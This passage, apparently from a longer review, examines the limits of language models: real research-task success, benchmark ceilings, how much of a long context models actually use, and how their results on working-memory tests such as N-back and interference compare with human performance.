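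Models also do worse on everyday research than on METR's self-contained tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the company's real research tasks that take two to four hours and 35% of those that take four to eight. The tasks they completed about half the time were thus at most a tenth as long as a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. He is right that a horizon measured on clean tasks doesn't apply to messy ones, and METR itself expects horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. But OpenAI's figures for March were 23% and 13%, so the agents' success rates at least doubled in seven months.

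Models have also scored low on METR's expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an AI would achieve the same improvement. METR tested six models on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, where people spend roughly $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%.

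### Evidence for a lasting ceiling

A low score is weak evidence about how later models will do until several generations have failed to improve on the same test while getting better at other things. Researchers must also have checked the official answers and tried a better harness and more computation, since each of these has raised scores that looked like limits of the models. The case for a lasting limit is much stronger if someone can explain why models fail and use that explanation to predict where a new model will fail. FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 don't come close to meeting this standard. The judgment tasks might, but METR has only just introduced them, and one round of results can't show a trend.

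Apple's puzzle collapse doesn't meet it either, because Apple tested a single generation of models. The theoretical limit on what a transformer can compute in one forward pass does meet it, because that limit follows from the design. But the limit leaves a lot of room for improvement, and the proof doesn't show that today's models are near it on the tasks people care about. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's 50% horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes when it answers without a written chain of thought, well above the earlier trend.

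It is equally wrong to conclude from a series of beaten benchmarks that no ceiling exists. In OpenAI results that Willison lists, Astra scored 100% on one security benchmark, ExploitBench, and 42.4% on another, ExploitGym, so a model can get a perfect score on one test and still fail often on another in the same field. ARC Prize declined to call Astra a general intelligence because ARC Prize's games have fixed rules and definite goals.

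The benchmarks on which models have passed earlier ceilings are also a biased sample of tasks. Developers reward reasoning models for answers that a program can check, and benchmark designers prefer these answers too because scoring them is cheap and objective. Benchmarks therefore tend to cover the tasks on which training is most effective. A lasting limit on, for example, choosing a good research question could go unnoticed while one benchmark after another saturates.

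## How much of a long context can a model use?

Developers publish the size of a model's context window, which limits how much text it can process at once. A timeline in *The Cognitive Divergence* (2026) lists windows of 512 tokens for the original transformer of 2017, 2,048 for GPT-3, 128,000 for GPT-4 Turbo, and, by early 2026, one million for Claude Opus 4.6 and two million for xAI's Grok 4.20. A million tokens is enough for about eight novels of ordinary length.

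A model's stated context window is the amount of text it accepts. The model's effective context length is the longest input on which it still performs well, which depends on the task and the standard for good performance. Gemini 1.5 Pro accepts at least a million tokens, but one research group's test gave an effective length of over 128,000 tokens and another's gave 2,000.

### Needles in haystacks

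The standard test is the needle in a haystack, which Gregory Kamradt popularised in 2023. The tester hides a sentence (the needle) at a chosen depth in a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and asks the model about it, then repeats this at many depths and lengths. In one version, the needle is "One of the special magic numbers for long-context is: 12345", and the tester asks the model for the special magic number for long-context.

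Many models get nearly perfect scores on needle tests, but these tests are easy. The question repeats most of the needle's words, so a model can find the answer by matching words, much like the search function in a text editor. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024), which tests models on claims that readers wrote about whole books, adds that a needle unrelated to the surrounding text is easier to find, and that a one-sentence needle limits how much evidence the question can require. A needle test doesn't measure whether a model can combine distant passages, such as a definition on page 3 of a contract and an exception on page 90.

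### Where the answer is

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in the Middle*, gave models a question that someone had typed into Google, along with 10, 20 or 30 short passages from Wikipedia. Exactly one passage contained the answer. A search system had chosen the others as the most relevant passages without it. The researchers then moved the right passage around, using 2,655 questions. With 20 passages, accuracy was as follows:

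| Position of the right passage | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Claude 1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 75.8% | 59.9% |
| 5th | 57.2% | 55.9% |
| 10th | 53.8% | 56.8% |
| 15th | 55.4% | 57.2% |
| 20th | 63.2% | 60.1% |
| No passages at all | 56.1% | 48.3% |
| Only the right passage | 88.3% | 76.1% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse with the answer in the tenth passage than with no passages. This comparison may slightly overstate the problem, because the prompt restricted the model to the search results, so it may not have given answers it could have produced from its training. Still, the 22-point drop from first to tenth place is large, and it occurred with inputs of only about 3,000 tokens, within the model's 4,000-token window. A version with a 16,000-token window did no better on the same inputs. Claude 1.3 showed the same pattern but varied by only about four points, so the severity depended on the model.

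Part of the difficulty is that these models process text in one direction. In another test, Liu and colleagues listed up to 300 pairs of random identifiers and asked for the partner of one of them. The accuracy of the 16,000-token GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 45.6% at the worst position in the list, but rose to 100% when the researchers put the request before the list as well as after it. A transformer of this kind processes each pair using only the text up to that point, so a request can affect how the pairs are processed only if it comes before them. Repeating the request hardly helped with the Wikipedia passages.

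Models don't always do worst with information in the middle of a long input. *HELMET* (2024), which extended the experiment to 128,000 tokens, reports that models generally favoured the most recent text and often did better with a needle in the middle than with one at the start.

### Stated and effective length

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on more than search, using 13 tasks at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Some tasks added decoy needles or asked for several needles at once. In others, the model had to follow a chain of variables (X1 = 12345, X2 = X1, and so on), find the most frequent words in a list, or answer a question from a paragraph hidden among others. The paper defined a model's effective length as the longest input on which it scored above 85.6%, the score of the older Llama-2-7B at 4,000 tokens.

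| Model | Stated window | Effective length | Score at 4,000 | Score at 128,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1 million | over 128,000 | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| GPT-4 | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.6% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 128,000 | 64,000 | 96.5% | 66.6% |
| Qwen2 (72B) | 128,000 | 32,000 | 96.9% | 53.7% |
| LWM (7B) | 1 million | under 4,000 | 82.3% | 65.0% |

All 17 models had advertised windows of at least 32,000 tokens, but only ten passed the threshold at that length. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary, though. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 84.7% at 64,000 tokens, less than a point below the threshold, and this halved its effective length. LWM lost fewer points than Llama 3.1 (70B) between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, but it has almost no effective length because it started below the threshold. Effective length therefore reflects both how good a model is and how well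 it copes with longer inputs.

In one word-counting task at 128,000 tokens, the model Yi-34B copied over 80% of its output from the worked example in the prompt. When the text around the target consisted entirely of decoys, the model often returned a value located near the correct one. Hsieh and colleagues caution that they could not verify how well their artificial tasks represent real ones.

### Taking away the matching words

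*NoLiMa* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) keeps the single needle but removes the words it shared with the question. The text might mention that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering requires knowing that the opera house is in Dresden. A harder version replaces Dresden in the question with Saxony, the state that Dresden is in.

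The test covered 12 models with stated context windows of at least 128,000 tokens, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B. Most did well on texts of under 1,000 tokens, so they had the necessary knowledge. At 32,000 tokens, ten of the 12 fell below half their short-text scores. GPT-4o, one of the two exceptions, fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

Effective length here means the longest text on which a model keeps at least 85% of its short-text score. GPT-4o's effective length was 8,000 tokens and Gemini 1.5 Pro's was 2,000. Gemini's result on the earlier tasks therefore did not generalize to this one. Gemini could track variables and collect labelled numbers in very long texts, but it had trouble finding a sentence that was relevant only by association, which many real questions about a document require.

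### Does length hurt by itself?

A model can fail on a long text because it doesn't find the relevant part, or because it finds it but doesn't use it properly. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the second kind of failure. They took short problems that models can usually solve, put the information at the start and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of filler between them. The problems were grade-school mathematics, multiple-choice exam questions, programming tasks, and sums of three variables from a list of 50.

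In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 exam questions perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. But a model that can recite a problem on request may not use all of it when asked to solve it, so the recitation test alone can't rule out a failure to find the information.

Two further experiments are harder to explain away. First, the researchers replaced the filler with blank spaces. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model correctly worked out that x2 equals 100 and then claimed that it couldn't calculate x2 + 46 because it had no value for x2. Then they masked the filler completely, so that attention could reach only the problem itself. Accuracy still fell:

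| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, no gap | Gap of 30,000 masked tokens | Mistral-7B, no gap | Gap of 30,000 masked tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of variables | 97.0% | 47.0% | 66.0% | 32.0% |
| Grade-school maths | 86.1% | 66.5% | 64.5% | 49.4% |
| Exam questions | 62.8% | 41.7% | 53.8% | 42.0% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% | 34.8% | 26.9% |

With the filler masked, the model has nothing to search through, so these losses can't come from distraction. But ordinary text doesn't contain huge empty gaps, and Llama lost more on programming with masked filler (50 points) than with visible spaces (19.4). This suggests that the unusual input may itself have caused some of the loss.

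Larger commercial models lost much less accuracy when blank spaces were added. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o still added the variables perfectly. It lost 7 points on maths, 1 on the exam questions and 3.1 on programming, which is about five of the benchmark's 164 problems. Gemini 2.0 improved by 6 points on maths. The paper also reports huge losses for Claude on the exam questions, but its Claude results for adding variables and for programming are identical to the decimal at every length. This looks like a copying error, so its Claude results are best left aside. The evidence that length alone has a large effect is strong for two small open models but weak for the strongest models of the time.

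### Three suggested causes

One suspect is the dilution of attention. Suppose one relevant token has an attention score $s$ and $n$ irrelevant tokens have scores of 0. The relevant token then gets the share

$$w=\frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n}$$

The needle keeps at least half of the attention only if its score is at least $\ln n$, which is 6.9 for a thousand tokens and 13.8 for a million. This would explain the difference between the two kinds of needle, because a needle that repeats the question's words can get a very high score, while one that is only loosely associated with the question may not. Modarressi and colleagues favour this type of explanation. On their harder questions, accuracy fell as the text grew even when the needle stayed at the same distance from the end, so distance was not the main problem. Real attention has many heads and layers, and a model can learn to ignore filler, so the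 formula predicts the direction of the effect but not its size.

But dilution can't explain the losses with masked filler. The remaining difference there is distance, which points to position coding. Attention by itself takes no account of word order, so designers have to add it. Many models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to its position. If $R_i$ is the rotation for position $i$, then

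$$(R_i q)\cdot(R_j k)=q\cdot(R_{j-i}\,k)$$

so the match depends on how far apart the two tokens are. A model that has rarely seen tokens 30,000 places apart in training has had little practice with the rotations that such distances produce. Du and colleagues also put the problem right next to the question, with 30,000 spaces in front of both. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, although the distance was now the same as in the short version. Distance and dilution therefore each seem to do harm without the other, at least in small models.

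Changing the position coding helps somewhat. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) adjusts the coding to suit the question, which raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The score still fell by about half between the two lengths, as it had without the adjustment.

The third suggestion is that models train on too few long texts in which something important is far away. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) tested this by training Mistral-7B on artificial questions about texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Each answer depended on one or more segments of about 128 tokens, which could be anywhere in the text. The resulting model largely overcame the loss of information in the middle with the same architecture, so the weakness was not an architectural limit. Liu and colleagues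 found something similar with Flan-UL2, which has a different design. On inputs no longer than those it had trained on, its performance differed by only 1.9 points between the best and worst positions, and the weakness in the middle appeared only on longer inputs.

### What has improved in 2026?

Developers now mostly report results on MRCR, a harder needle test. The model reads a very long conversation that contains several near-identical requests, eight in the current version, and has to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the third poem about a given animal. The decoys closely resemble the target, but the question still describes the target directly.

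| Model | Eight-needle score near one million tokens |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.3% |

The Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 scores come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, the Gemini score from R&D World, the GPT-5.4 score from *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026), the Opus 4.7 score from All Things How, the Sol score from AnotherWrapper's *Mrcr V2 8 Needle 512k 1m*, and the Astra score from Willison. The scores are only roughly comparable. Developers measured most of them themselves, and the OpenAI scores cover inputs from 512,000 to a million tokens, while the others are for a million. R&D World also warns that the test has changed over time.

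Even so, such differences are too small to explain a rise from under 20% to over 96%. On this kind of retrieval, the best model's performance now barely drops at long lengths. But Claude Opus 4.7, although better at programming than Opus 4.6, scored less than half as much at a million tokens, and 59.2% against 91.9% at 256,000. A newer model can evidently have a much shorter effective length than its predecessor, even with the same stated window.

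Independent tests that require more than retrieval are less encouraging, though they used older models than Astra. *CorpusQA* (2026) asks questions that require analysis across a whole collection of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 80.2% at 128,000 tokens and 50.7% at a million, and the other two models tested at a million tokens did far worse. Part of the drop may come from having more documents to combine, which would also make the task harder for people. Chroma's *Context Rot* found that 18 earlier models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, became less reliable with length even at simple tasks such as copying repeated words. Chroma has an interest in that conclusion because it sells retrieval software, but the finding is consistent with the academic results.

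Astra's score shows that a current model can pick out one of eight similar items in a very long text, but not whether Astra would also notice the opera house.

### Getting round the window

Long inputs are slow and expensive as well as unreliable. *You don't need long context* (2026) measured several open models and found that each token can take about twice as long to produce late in a long context as at the start. Willison noted that in March 2026, OpenAI charged more per token once a prompt passed 272,000 tokens, and Google did so once it passed 200,000. Many systems therefore keep most of the material outside the context window.

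The most common method is retrieval, in which a search system picks out passages that seem relevant to the question and the model reads only those. The model never sees anything the search misses, and retrieving more passages doesn't necessarily help. When Liu and colleagues gave models 50 retrieved passages instead of 20, accuracy rose by only about 1.5 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 1 point for Claude 1.3, even though the larger sets included the answer more often. Retrieval is also less suited to questions that depend on every document. For example, 20 passages aren't enough to find which of 3,000 contracts has the longest notice period, unless someone has already extracted the notice periods.

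Du and colleagues had the model first copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contained only the copy. With 26,250 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on grade-school maths from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to its 70.6% with no filler. GPT-4o gained at most four points on one set of questions about documents, and nothing on another at 128,000 tokens. The method requires the model to recognise what is relevant, which was easy here because the filler was unrelated to the problem.

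Summarising, or compaction, replaces older parts of the context with a shorter version. The Decoder reports that Anthropic introduced automatic compaction, which runs before the window fills up, with Opus 4.6. *You don't need long context* found that frequent compaction reduced frontier models' accuracy little or not at all on a wide range of long tasks, while long contexts could be up to seven times as expensive with the largest open models. This is a strong argument for short contexts in practice, but the model has to write the summary before it is clear which details will be needed later. A detail that seemed trivial, such as the exact wording of an error message, may be gone when it turns out to matter, and an average score over many tasks can hide such losses.

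External notes avoid part of this problem, since a model can save full documents or intermediate results in files and reread them later. It must still select what to save, keep track of the file and detect when it is running out of room. *Context Language Models* (2026) asked three models to estimate how many tokens were in their context. At longer lengths, they tended to repeat the same few numbers, such as 6,200 or 9,800. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 tended to guess too low. Telling the models their token count along the way improved the estimates. Notes can also be a poor replacement for the original reasoning. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, Astra did much worse when it could carry forward only its written notes.

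## How do models compare with people on working-memory tests?

Working memory is the small amount of information that a person can hold and use at one moment. People can keep a phone number in mind long enough to dial it, for example, but not a number three times as long. Psychologists have measured these limits for decades, and researchers have now adapted some of their tests for LLMs. Many models did badly, even though their context windows have room for several novels, and some researchers concluded that LLMs have a working-memory limit much like ours.

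### Seven items or four chunks?

*The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (Miller, 1956) reviewed experiments in which people heard a list once and then repeated it. They could usually repeat about seven items, and this limit depended much more on the number of items than on the information in each. Miller had at first expected a limit on information, measured in bits (one bit settles a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers). A decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so seven digits carry about 23. If the limit were 23 bits, people would have remembered only two or three words picked from a list of a thousand (about 10 bits each), but 23 binary digits (one bit each). They remembered about five words and about nine binary digits.

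What counts as an item depends on what a person has learned. A chunk is a familiar group that someone can treat as one item. *The Relation Between Memory Speed and Capacity* gives the example of 911 007 101 123, which has twelve digits but only four chunks for a reader who recognises the groups. Miller described how Sidney Smith, another psychologist, trained himself to rename groups of binary digits. For example, replacing each group of three with its own number turns the 18 digits 101 000 100 111 001 110 into 5 0 4 7 1 6. After much practice, Smith could repeat about 40 binary digits without error, because he had made his chunks bigger rather than holding more of them.

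Miller suspected that the number seven appeared in several kinds of experiment by coincidence. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Nelson Cowan argued from a wide range of data that the real limit is three to five chunks. People reach seven partly by grouping items and repeating them silently. When Chen and Cowan prevented silent repetition in an experiment described in *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes*, participants recalled about three chunks, whether each was a single word or a pair of words they had learned together.

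The human working-memory limit of four items is an average over different materials. People can hold four or five colours but only one or two shaded cubes, and psychologists still disagree about how to define and measure the limit, as *Modelling Working Memory Capacity* explains.

### Four chunks and a million tokens

A context window of a million tokens doesn't make a model's memory 250,000 times as large as a person's, because the window size and these four chunks measure different things. The units also differ, since a tokenizer cuts up text according to fixed rules, while a person's chunks change with learning. Even a perfect conversion rate between tokens and chunks wouldn't make the two numbers comparable.

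In a memory test, the experimenter takes the list away and the participant has to remember it. A person allowed to keep the list could easily read out 4,000 digits. A model's earlier text stays in the context window, where attention can draw on all of it at every step, so the model is more like someone with a book open on the desk. A 300-page novel has perhaps 90,000 words, but nobody would say that its reader has a working memory of 90,000 words.

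The comparison with a page isn't exact, because attention returns a weighted average, in which similar items can blur together. So a model can have trouble selecting the right item even though that item is in its context.

According to one influential theory, the human limit on working memory has less to do with storage than with keeping attention on what matters while other things interfere. A model might have a limit of that kind however long its context window is, so working-memory tests can still be useful for models.

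### How the N-back task works

Most researchers have used the N-back task, in which participants see a series of letters, one at a time, and decide whether each matches the letter N positions earlier. In a 2-back task with the letters B, F, B, K, K, the second B is a match because the letter two places earlier is also B. The second K is not a match, because the letter two places earlier is B, but participants may be tempted to answer "match" because the letter just before it is K. An item like this, which repeats a recent one at the wrong distance, is called a lure. Because of lures, participants can't rely on a vague feeling of having just seen a letter. Participants have to remember the order of the letters and update it every time a new one appears.

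Accuracy can be a misleading score on this task. If eight of 24 letters are matches, someone who always answers "no match" is right 67% of the time without remembering anything. Psychologists therefore use sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", which takes account of a preference for one answer:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, the share of real matches that the participant calls matches, and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, the share of non-matches that the participant wrongly calls matches. The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. With 90% hits and 20% false alarms,

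$$d'=z(0.9)-z(0.2)\approx 1.28-(-0.84)=2.12$$

A participant who ignores the letters and answers "match" 30% of the time has 30% hits and 30% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 0. A participant with 69% hits and 31% false alarms has a d′ of about 1, which is only a little better than chance.

### ChatGPT's apparent limit of three

*Working Memory Capacity of ChatGPT* (Gong, Wan and Wang, 2024) tested GPT-3.5 on 50 series of 24 letters at each level from 1-back to 3-back. In a spatial version, each item was a grid of text characters with an X in one cell, and the model had to indicate whether the X had been in the same cell N grids earlier. In both versions, d′ fell sharply as N increased, reaching about 1 at 3-back with letters.

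Gong and colleagues had set a d′ of around 1 as the limit of a model's capacity, so they concluded that ChatGPT's working-memory capacity was about three. Human performance also drops markedly at 3-back, as they illustrated with data from a 2010 study. They found the resemblance striking and suggested that it might reflect a fundamental constraint in the model's architecture.

Their own results give reasons for doubt. They chose the threshold of 1, and a stricter one would have given a smaller capacity. When they added a few random symbols such as # and % to each letter and told the model to ignore them, its d′ was not reliably above 1 even at 1-back. The model may simply have had trouble reading the input. They compared the effect to that of distractions on people, but a few extra symbols would hardly make a person forget the previous letter.

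GPT-4 did far better, with a d′ well above 1 at all three levels. Gong and colleagues didn't test harder levels because of the cost. GPT-4 is also a transformer, so GPT-3.5's limit of three was not caused by something all transformers share.

### Was the model doing the right task?

A low score on a 2-back task doesn't show that the model was trying to do 2-back. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, reused the same letter series but had models name the letters they were comparing, in answers such as "a and k are different". Before each test, the models saw a complete series with the correct answers. The researchers then counted how often each model named the correct earlier letter:

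| Model | 1-back | 2-back | 3-back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 100% | 9% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 100% | 57% | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | 51% | 43% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 100% | 81% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 99% | 93% |

On n-back tests, Qwen 1.5 14B almost always named the previous letter, whatever N was, so in effect it was doing the 1-back task well. If a person made such consistent errors, we would assume they had misunderstood the instructions. Explaining the task again didn't help. Over ten short practice series, with a correction after every mistake, the model never got two in a row right.

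Gemma 2 27B started with 2-back but had drifted to 1-back by about halfway through the series. When Hu and Lewis replaced its earlier answers with 1-back answers, it became more likely to keep giving them. Sinha and colleagues found a similar effect on long additions, where a record full of mistakes led to more mistakes. GPT-3.5 tended to drift too, so the limit of three that Gong and colleagues measured was at least partly an average over two different tasks.

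Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, found something similar in the spatial version. They measured how strongly models from the Qwen2.5 family favoured "match" over "no match" on each grid, and checked which earlier grid best predicted this preference. The best predictor was the immediately preceding grid, even under 2-back and 3-back instructions.

The best model in Hu and Lewis's study, Llama 3.1 70B, could do much more than 3-back. After seeing worked examples of every level from 1-back to 10-back, it answered correctly 72% of the time at 10-back. That percentage appears to include all 24 letters in a series, and the correct answer for the first ten is just "none" because no letter comes ten places before them. If the model got all of those right, it named the correct letter for about half of the other 14. That is still far better than guessing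 among 20 letters, and people already struggle at 3-back.

Misunderstanding and limited memory are hard to separate completely, since a model that lacks the memory for 2-back may do 1-back instead. In another experiment, Hu and Lewis had models list the last two or three letters before giving each answer. Accuracy rose a lot, even for the weakest models. The list makes the task clearer, but it also puts the letters the model needs right beside the answer, so the result fits both explanations. Hu and Lewis claim only that misunderstanding and drift explain part of the poor performance, and their evidence supports that.

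They also point out that people wouldn't have time to recite the letters at every step. If an answer format that no human participant could use changes the score this much, the original score is a poor measure of capacity.

Lures seem to affect models, however. Gong and colleagues were surprised that GPT-3.5 did better on larger grids, and guessed that there was less interference between positions. Liang and colleagues found support for this. If the X moves at random, the chance that it repeats at least one of three other recent positions is about 30% on a three-by-three grid but 6% on a seven-by-seven grid, so small grids produce many more lures. In the 1-back task, the models were worse at telling matches from non-matches when the non-matches were lures, on all but the smallest grid.

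### Old values that get in the way

Lures are one source of interference, the loss of accuracy that occurs when similar items compete with the one needed. Psychologists call interference proactive when older information disrupts newer information, as when someone keeps typing an old password. They call it retroactive when newer information disrupts older information, as when someone who has used a new password for a year can't recall the old one.

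Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, tested LLMs for proactive interference. They gave each of 46 labels, called keys, such as "visual art" and "landform", between 3 and 400 successive values, and mixed the updates to different keys at random. The model then had to give the latest value of every key. At 400 updates per key, the list contains 18,400 entries, but nearly all the latest values are among the last few hundred. A short program could do the task perfectly by overwriting each key's old value.

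Accuracy fell roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of updates $u$:

$$\text{accuracy}\approx a-b\log_2 u$$

where $a$ and $b$ differ between models. Each doubling of the updates thus costs about the same number of percentage points. Going from 3 to 400 updates takes about seven doublings, so a model that loses 14 points each time falls from 100% to almost zero. Many models did fall that far, while the largest still did fairly well at 400. The curve also depended on the order of the list. When the updates were no longer shuffled, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some threshold and then dropped to almost nothing.

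Most errors were old values of the right key. When there were few updates, the wrong answers were values from just before the correct one. As the number of updates grew, models gave much older values, and eventually some that had never been on the list.

More updates also make the input longer, and length alone can reduce accuracy. Wang and Sun therefore held the length constant in another experiment. They gave every key a fixed number of updates, 125 or 350, and varied only the number of keys in the question. Accuracy again fell with the logarithm of that number. Llama 4 Maverick was right almost every time when it had to report two keys, but less than 5% of the time when it had to report all 46.

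This rules out length as the cause of that drop. But it doesn't isolate the effect of old values, because each key had the same number of them in the easy and hard versions. The versions differed in how many answers the model had to give. A better control would keep the question the same and replace some of the old values with unrelated text of the same length.

Wang and Sun also made the values longer by joining several words. Accuracy fell below 40% for every model at ten words and below 5% at forty. They compared this to the human word-length effect (people remember fewer long words than short ones) and argued that all these kinds of load draw on a single limited resource, like working memory. A simpler explanation is that errors compound, since every word in the value had to be right. A model that got each word right 91% of the time would get all ten words right 39% of the time and all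 forty right 2% of the time.

Wang and Sun compared 30 open models to find out which resist interference best. Those with more parameters did significantly better, but those with larger context windows did not. Size and window together explained only 26% of the variation, so other differences between the models mattered more. Still, this is good evidence that developers can enlarge the window without making a model better at keeping similar items apart. A chain of thought improved accuracy in only one of four pairs of models, though these tests stopped at around 100 updates because the models ran out of room for their reasoning.

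Telling a model to forget all previous updates to a key barely helped, and the errors instead clustered around the values just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting, near the end of the list, a fake question about the current values and a fake answer from the model, then presenting the remaining updates as a new task. With this change, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it normally did at 30 to 45.

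Wang and Sun write that human accuracy, by contrast, levels off as old values accumulate, and that people can deliberately forget items when asked. They base these claims on studies from 2009 and 2014 and report no human participants of their own. Their task has no sensible human version. Someone who can hold about four chunks could not keep track of 46 changing values by listening. Someone with a printed list could get them all right by searching upwards from the bottom, but that would not test their working memory.

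### The first value and the latest

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *Transformers Remember First, Forget Last*, tested how much earlier and later items interfere with each other. They gave 39 models a first value for each of 46 categories, followed by 3 to 300 updates per category, and asked for either the first value or the latest one. With 300 updates, the models gave the correct first value 27% of the time on average, but the correct latest value only about 2% of the time. Across the whole range, every model did better on the first value, so earlier items disrupted later ones more than the reverse.

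Chattaraj and Raj call this the opposite of the human pattern, but they didn't test people either. According to their own literature review, retroactive interference is often stronger in people in experiments like theirs, but proactive interference can be stronger too, depending on how similar the items are, how well people learned the first ones and how long they wait before recalling them.

The layout may also have made the first values easier to find, because they were listed together at the top while the latest ones were scattered among shuffled updates. A transformer can also recognise a first value as soon as it appears, because the category has no earlier one, but nothing marks the latest value as the last when it appears. The result is therefore evidence about how models handle such lists, but only weak evidence that their memory works like human memory in reverse.

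The exact figures are uncertain because the paper's tables contradict each other. At 300 updates, o1's accuracy on the first value is 86% in one table and 100% in another, and Llama 3.2 3B's is 4% in one and 76% in another. All six reasoning models also scored exactly zero on the latest value from 50 updates onwards, which is odd because the other models averaged 54% at 50 updates. Wang and Sun found no such gap in most of their comparisons of reasoning and ordinary models.

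The two studies also disagree about the effect of model size. Chattaraj and Raj found that larger models were better at recalling the first value but not the latest one, whereas Wang and Sun found that they were better at recalling the latest value. Wang and Sun's result is more trustworthy because they used only open models with known parameter counts. Chattaraj and Raj had to estimate the size of many closed models, including GPT-5, which they put at 2.5 trillion parameters.

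Their most interesting result may be the difference between two generations of one model family. With 300 updates, Claude Opus 4 gave the latest value 4% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 gave it 72%. If those numbers are right, near-total failure under heavy interference was a limit of particular models, and Anthropic largely overcame it without abandoning the transformer. GPT-6 Astra's 96% on retrieving one of eight near-identical requests is consistent with this, although eight requests are far fewer than 300 updates.

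### How far does the likeness go?

Models and people are both worse at picking out an item when similar ones compete with it, and their mistakes tend to be items that were recently correct. This similarity is useful when designing software around a model. If a patient's record includes every past blood-pressure reading, a model may mistake an old reading for the current one, as a tired nurse might, and removing outdated readings should help both.

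The resemblance may not have a common cause. In *Dispelling the magic*, a commentary on Cowan's article, Taatgen argued that psychologists' theories of memory should explain limited capacity rather than use it as an explanation. The point applies even more to models. Saying that GPT-3.5 failed at 3-back because it had a capacity of three only restates its score. Hu and Lewis looked for the cause and found that models were doing 1-back instead.

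The idea of a single capacity also fits models poorly. People with a larger working memory tend to resist interference better, which is one reason psychologists treat working memory as a general ability. Among the 39 models, how well a model recalled first values was almost unrelated to how well it recalled latest values ($R^2=0.04$, where 1 is a perfect relationship). The contradictory tables make this result less certain, but it counts against Wang and Sun's proposal that all resistance to interference depends on a single resource.

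A fairer comparison would give people and models the same access to the material. Researchers could let people keep the list and limit their time, or test models on information that appears nowhere in the text. Hu and Lewis mention a task of the second kind, in which a model has to complete "The spouse of the performer of *Imagine* was" without writing anything down first. In a single forward pass, the model has to work out that the performer was John Lennon and use that result to get to Yoko Ono. Biran and colleagues found in 2024 that early layers complete the first step but later layers often fail at the second. Holding an unwritten result long enough to use it is much closer to what psychologists mean by working memory than finding a letter that is still in the text.

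## Why do models make memory errors when nothing has been forgotten?

When a person gets a 2-back question wrong, the letter may have faded from memory. That can't happen to an LLM, because the whole series is still in its context window. Yet LLMs make the same characteristic mistake as people. They answer "match" to lures, which are letters that appeared earlier in the series but not two places back. Researchers have proposed two explanations and tested them by examining what happens inside models when they answer wrongly.

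### Two explanations for one wrong answer

In the earlier 2-back series B, F, B, K, K, the model should compare the second K with the second B, but suppose it answers "match".

On the precision account, attention landed partly on the wrong item. The model should have attended only to the B, but it gave (say) 55% of the weight to the B and 45% to the K beside it. It therefore retrieved a blend of the two letters, which resembled K closely enough to count as a match.

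According to the interference account, the model correctly attended to the B, but other heads and earlier layers also carried traces of the first K into the vector from which the model decides. Those traces pushed the decision towards "match", even though the model had retrieved the right letter. People reading a timetable can go wrong in the same two ways, by following the wrong row or by following the right row and getting confused by a time printed above it.

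If imprecise attention causes the errors, attention should be off target when the model is wrong, and sharpening it should help. If interference from competing letters causes them, attention should be on target even when the model is wrong, and removing those letters should help much more than sharpening attention.

### A single layer that spreads its attention

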